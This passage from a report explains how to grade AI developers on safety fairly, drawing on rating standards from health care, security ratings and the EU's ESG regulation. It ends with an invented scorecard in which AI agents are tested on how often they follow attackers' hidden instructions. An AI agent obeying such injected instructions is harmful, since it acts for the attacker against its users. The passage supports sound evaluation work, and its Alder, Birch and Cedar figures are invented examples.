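Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each promise, for example six months after making it, and whether they would have done it anyway. A company's own answer to the second question would be self-serving, but a dated record of its practices before and after the promise would be useful. Researchers could test the effect of publication more directly by following the Wisconsin design. Many smaller AI developers have never appeared on a scorecard, so a publisher could grade some publicly, send others their grades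 in private, and give the rest no grades for a year.

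## How to build and publish a defensible scorecard

A publisher that wants to grade AI developers can borrow rules from other fields. Statisticians, regulators and business groups have long argued over how to rate schools, hospitals and companies fairly, and some have published standards.

### Standards from other fields

British governments introduced performance indicators across the public services in the 1990s, and the Royal Statistical Society later set up a working party to examine them. *Performance indicators* (Bird, Cox and colleagues, 2005) concluded that such monitoring can be productive if done well and destructive if done badly.

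For years, the National Quality Forum decided which measures of health care quality to endorse in the United States. Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, took over that job in 2023.

Commercial cybersecurity raters score how well other companies protect their networks. Insurance Journal (2017) reported complaints from rated companies that the raters kept their methods secret. A group of companies and raters then agreed on six rules, which appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* (2022).

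The only one of the four standards with the force of law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which covers ESG ratings.

| Standard | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues | A protocol written in advance, a measure of uncertainty with every result, independent scrutiny | Recommendations to government |
| National Quality Forum | Evidence that a measure is important, reliable and valid, and then that it is feasible and usable | Battelle now runs endorsement |
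| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Open methods, a right to challenge, validation, notice of changes, independence from sales, confidentiality | Voluntary, with 40 listed supporters |
| European Union | Disclosure of methods and conflicts, separation from consulting, fact-checking by rated companies, a complaints procedure | In application since 2 July 2026 |

The voluntary standards depend on goodwill. Sheila Bird, who chaired the working party, asked in Significance's *Hospital league tables* whether the group's report would get departments to choose better indicators "this time around", so she evidently wasn't sure. The security rater SecurityScorecard (2025) says it works to keep its ratings in line with the Chamber's principles, but that is the company's own account.

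The European rules on ESG ratings are still new. ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, guidance from the EU's securities regulator, gave existing raters until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation, with lighter rules for small ones. According to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026), the detailed rules on disclosure and on separating rating from other business came out only on 28 July. Those detailed rules apply retroactively from 2 July, according to Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*.

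The European Union did not write this regulation for AI safety scorecards, and the regulation exempts nonprofits that publish free ratings for non-commercial purposes, though it asks them to try to meet the transparency requirements. A publisher such as the Future of Life Institute could follow the rules voluntarily.

### Before scoring

A publisher should start by writing down whose decision the scorecard is meant to inform and what it will claim. Bird and colleagues distinguish three purposes of performance data: finding out what works, identifying how well particular institutions perform, and letting the public hold ministers to account. A sample of institutions is enough for the first and third, but identifying the weak ones requires assessing them all. A scorecard that tells buyers which AI products to avoid should therefore cover every major product, or list the missing ones with reasons.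 Stelling and colleagues similarly named six companies that had promised a safety framework but had not published one.

The claim should be specific enough for someone to disprove. "This developer is safe" is too vague. "In its default settings, this product followed hidden malicious instructions in fewer than 5% of our tests" is better because another tester could repeat the tests and get a different answer.

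A scorecard has to grade the same unit that its claims describe. Bird and colleagues point out that much of the variation in pupils' results arises between classrooms, and that analysts can't recover it from data that records only the school. For the same reason, publishers of AI scorecards should record the model version, settings, filters and means of access for every test, even if they plan to publish one result per developer.

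For each indicator, the publisher should explain in a sentence why a better score ought to mean less harm, and cite the evidence. The National Quality Forum similarly expected measures of medical care to have evidence linking the care to patients' health. For many AI indicators, the publisher will have to say that experts expect a benefit but nobody has tested it. The publisher can still use these indicators, as long as readers can see how little evidence supports them.

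A second sentence should describe the easiest way to improve the score without making anyone safer. Bird and colleagues give the example of a prison indicator that counts only proven assaults on prisoners, which gives prisons a reason not to investigate. Ambulance services had a target of reaching life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some appear to have changed when they started the clock or which calls they classed as life-threatening. A count of the incidents an AI developer has confirmed has the same weakness as the prison indicator. Publishing it beside the number of sessions the developer reviewed would help.

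The indicator also has to be able to detect the change the publisher hopes to see. A prison service that runs about 30,000 random drug tests a year has a good chance of detecting a fall in positive results from 5% to 4.5%, according to Bird and colleagues. A safety test with 500 prompts would have very little chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

The publisher should put all of this in a protocol, along with the scoring rules, any weights, the checks on the data and the rule for what to publish, and release it before scoring anyone. If the publisher settles these later, readers can't tell whether it chose them after seeing who would win. New indicators often give unexpected results, so it is sensible to test them first on old evidence or on companies outside the scorecard.

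### Scoring the evidence

Every answer about a practice needs one of four labels: done, not done, not disclosed or not applicable. Suppose a scorecard covers 30 practices. A company has done 12 of them, has not done 6 and has disclosed nothing about 9, and the other 3 don't apply to it. Its score is 12 out of the 27 that apply, or 44%, if it has done none of the undisclosed 9, and 21 out of 27, or 78%, if it has done them all. Publishing both figures shows how much of a low score could be due to nondisclosure.

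If a company didn't request a rating, the European Union requires the rater to disclose whether the company took part and whether the rater had access to its management and relevant internal documents. With a similar note beside each AI developer's grade, newspaper readers in July 2026 would have known which companies had ignored the survey.

At least two people should score each item without seeing each other's answers and, ideally, without knowing which company they are scoring. It is easy to remove the names from model responses, but a specialist will recognise most safety frameworks from the first page. The publisher should report how often the scorers agreed before they discussed anything, and keep all the original scores. ESG raters have to keep their records for at least five years, in enough detail for someone to reproduce a rating.

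If the publisher can also audit a few companies in person, it shouldn't audit only those with bad scores. Bird and colleagues suggest inspecting some institutions that seem to do well, some that seem to do badly and a larger number chosen at random, without telling the inspectors which are which. The results would show whether the scores predict what inspectors find, and would help settle arguments like the one over Mid Staffordshire.

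### Letting companies correct the facts

People whose work is rated often can't do much about a bad indicator. NHS England's *The Good Indicators Guide* (2017) warns health staff that they may be stuck with a tool they "can neither challenge nor improve". A correction period partly addresses this problem and also catches the publisher's own mistakes.

Under the EU regulation, a rater must notify a company at least two full working days before issuing its first rating. The company can see the data for free and point out factual errors, but it may not influence the method or the result. Two days is too short for a scorecard with dozens of indicators, and two weeks would be more reasonable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that raters should mark a rating as disputed until they resolve the dispute, and that a company should have this right whether or not it is the rater's customer.

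Corrections favour companies that reply, as they did in the 2025 transparency index. To reduce this advantage, a publisher could ask a researcher who did no scoring to review each unresponsive company's file for points the company should have received. Complaints should also go to someone who wasn't involved in the rating, as the EU regulation requires.

Under one of the Chamber's principles, raters should not publicise an individual organisation's rating. Public scorecards that rely on reputation would be useless if they followed that rule. But the same principle also forbids passing on details that could lead directly to a break-in, and AI publishers should follow that part. A tester can report that a jailbreak worked without publishing the jailbreak itself.

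### Publishing and updating the results

If the publisher combines indicators, it should recalculate the results with several reasonable sets of weights, listed in the protocol, and announce only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

Each result also needs an interval, and broad bands will serve most readers better than decimals. A simple rule rates a product as below the limit if its whole interval is below it, above the limit if its whole interval is above it, and unclear otherwise. Without the unclear band, small samples can produce very unfair ratings. Bird and colleagues calculate that for a teacher to be 99% confident that at least 75% of a class of 30 will pass a test, the expected pass rate has to be close to 90%. A developer that has to pass a short safety test faces much the same problem.

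Every entry should show the date of its evidence and the version it describes, and the publisher should mark an entry as expired when the developer withdraws that version. This would have made it easier to spot that the infographic of January 2026 was out of date, though it would not have prevented the mistake.

When the scoring rules change, readers need to know which scores moved as a result. The Chamber asks raters to give notice and explain how a change may affect existing ratings, and ESG raters must explain any upgrade or downgrade that results from a material change in their methods. The best way to show the effect is to score one edition under both the old and new rules. If that is too expensive, the publisher should start a new series and not join it to the old one. A public log should list each correction and change, with its date, reason and effect on the results.

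### Raters with ties to the companies they rate

Few people understand AI safety well enough to grade it, and developers want to hire the same people. Ties between graders and developers are therefore common, and a tie doesn't by itself show that a grade is biased.

SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, and then graded it. G42 came third of twelve with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and second on governance with 38%. Stelling and colleagues disclosed SaferAI's role in two footnotes, one attached to the overall results.

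SaferAI may have favoured G42, but an impartial scorer might also have given it a good score, because a company that takes advice from SaferAI will probably write a framework that meets SaferAI's criteria. Even then, the score would be less independent evidence of quality than the same score at a company that had never spoken to SaferAI.

A rough check of the published scores shows that one or two generous judgements could not explain G42's third place. G42 leads Meta by three percentage points, and lowering its score on one average criterion from 50% to 25% would reduce its total by about 0.4 points. It would take about eight such changes to bring the two level. Having someone from outside SaferAI score G42 would be an easy safeguard.

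ESG raters face a stricter rule, which bars them from offering consulting from the same legal entity. ESMA's *Consulting activities to investors or undertakings* (2026) explains that consulting includes helping clients improve their rating by advising on disclosures or strategy. Tax advice doesn't count, because it has little to do with the rating. Under the same rule, SaferAI would probably have had to choose between advising G42 and grading it.

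Gray Swan works for AI laboratories but says it funds its public tests itself. Self-funding means that no developer buys a particular result, but Gray Swan could still have a reason to avoid offending a client. To check for this, it could let an outside tester rerun a sample of its private test items on models from clients and other companies. If Gray Swan's results were more favorable than the outside tester's for clients but not for other companies, that would be evidence of bias.

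Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron models, helped Artificial Analysis draw up its list of business risks. Artificial Analysis chose the harms for the first version of its Safety Index partly because its industry partners had identified them as the most concerning. A partner could use that influence to steer a ranking towards subjects that its own models handle well, although there is no evidence that Nvidia did. Working on the list with Nvidia did not stop Gray Swan, another of the 26 partners, from publishing some of the worst results of 2026 for a Nemotron model.

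The standards conflict on whether rated companies should help design the method. Bird and colleagues want the people being monitored to have substantial input, because they know what is practicable and how others might cheat. Under the EU regulation, rated companies should not influence the method at all. A reasonable compromise is to consult every company openly while the protocol is a draft, publish their comments, and stop accepting suggestions about the method once scoring starts. Readers should be wary of a design that only some of the rated companies helped to shape.

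The EU's rules for individual raters would also suit a field where people often move between developers and evaluators. Analysts may not help rate a company if they own its shares outside a diversified fund, or if they worked there in the past year in a job that might create a conflict of interest. After rating a company, they must wait nine months before taking a senior management job there. Such strict rules may be impractical for small nonprofits, but they can publish each scorer's recent employers, shareholdings and funding, and excuse scorers from grading companies they have close ties to.

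### An invented scorecard for three developers

Suppose a city council wants to buy an AI agent that reads staff email and edits files, and an independent publisher compares products from three developers. The publisher's protocol limits the scorecard's claim to unauthorised actions by these agents in their default settings. It allows an agent to follow an attacker's hidden instructions at most 5% of the time.

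**Practices**

| Practice | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Evidence checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for approval before the agent deletes files | Done | Done | Not applicable (it cannot delete files) | 2 March 2027 |
| Limits which outside addresses the agent can email | Not done | Done | Done (corrected on 9 March) | 9 March 2027 |
| Reviews logs for unauthorised actions | Done | Not disclosed | Done | 2 March 2027 |
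| Gives customers 30 days' notice of a new model | Done | Not done | Not disclosed | 3 March 2027 |

Two scorers agreed on 11 of the 12 answers before discussing them.

**Tests, 8 to 12 March 2027**

| | Alder 4.1 | Birch 2.0 | Cedar 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed hidden instructions, out of 500 attempts | 10 (2.0%) | 14 (2.8%) | 60 (12.0%) |
| 95% interval | 1.1–3.6% | 1.7–4.6% | 9.4–15.1% |
| Band | Below 5% | Below 5% | Above 5% |
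| Finished harmless tasks, out of 200 | 150 (75%) | 180 (90%) | 182 (91%) |
| 95% interval | 69–80% | 85–93% | 86–94% |

**Incidents, January to December 2026, all versions**

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known incidents | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sessions reviewed | 2 million | Not disclosed | 200,000 |
| Incidents per million sessions reviewed | 2.0 | Unknown | 5.0 |
| 95% interval | 0.5–5.1 | Unknown | 0.1–28 |

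Under the panels, the publisher states who paid for the work, whether any scorer had ties to the three developers, and what has changed since the first version.

The scorecard has no overall rank. A rank would have hidden the effect of the chosen weights and the gaps in the evidence. Suppose the publisher had ranked the agents by a weighted average of the share of hidden instructions each resisted and the share of tasks each finished. Alder would come last with equal weights, but it would overtake Cedar if resistance had more than about 62% of the weight. Birch would come first with almost any weights, although nobody outside the company knows whether it looks for incidents.

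The council can still use the scorecard to make a decision. Cedar's agent failed the test that matters most for a system that reads email from strangers. Alder's and Birch's agents did about equally well on that test, and Birch's finished more of the work. Before choosing Birch over Alder, the council should therefore ask Birch how it reviews its logs and try to get notice of model changes written into the contract.

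The publisher also sends journalists a 60-word note:

> This scorecard compares three AI agents, not their developers' overall safety. In March 2027 tests, Alder's and Birch's agents followed attackers' hidden instructions less often than Cedar's. The tests can't show which of those two did better. Birch hasn't disclosed whether it looks for incidents, so its count of zero doesn't show that none occurred. There is no overall winner. Results apply only to the versions tested.

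### Will anyone read it without a single grade?

Many publishers would object that a scorecard with three tables and no winner makes a poor headline. A busy buyer may not read past the first table, and publishers can't embarrass a developer into improving with a scorecard that nobody reads. This objection is serious because a nonprofit publisher has little leverage besides public attention.

The press coverage of the Future of Life Institute's index supports the objection only in part. The index's letter grades probably attracted some reporters, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported no grades and Axios led with the weakened pledges, so a clear finding can apparently attract coverage too. In the invented example, the finding might be that one of three agents sold to councils obeyed attackers in 12% of tests. Nobody seems to have tested how much attention a scorecard loses by leaving out the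 grade. A publisher could find out by sending half of its press list a release that leads with a grade and the other half one that leads with a finding, then comparing the amount and accuracy of the coverage.

Security ratings show that people can pay attention to a single score without trusting it. SecurityWeek observed that companies were buying such scores even though the value of reducing a complex security programme to one score is not always clear or verifiable.

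Under a European Union compromise, ESG raters should give separate environmental, social and governance ratings, but they may publish a combined one if they disclose the weight of each part and explain how they chose the weights. A scorecard publisher that needs to grade AI developers could likewise grade practices and tests separately, with any total beneath the two grades in smaller type. It shouldn't turn incident counts into a grade until developers disclose comparable figures for use and detection.

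A single grade is most dangerous when money depends on it. When the British government rated hospitals with stars, a third star could be worth more than a million pounds to a hospital, according to Plus' *Monitoring monitors*. A government that wants to make AI safety a condition of purchase should base the condition on the specific test or practice that matters for that purchase, allow for uncertainty, and leave the overall grade out of the contract.
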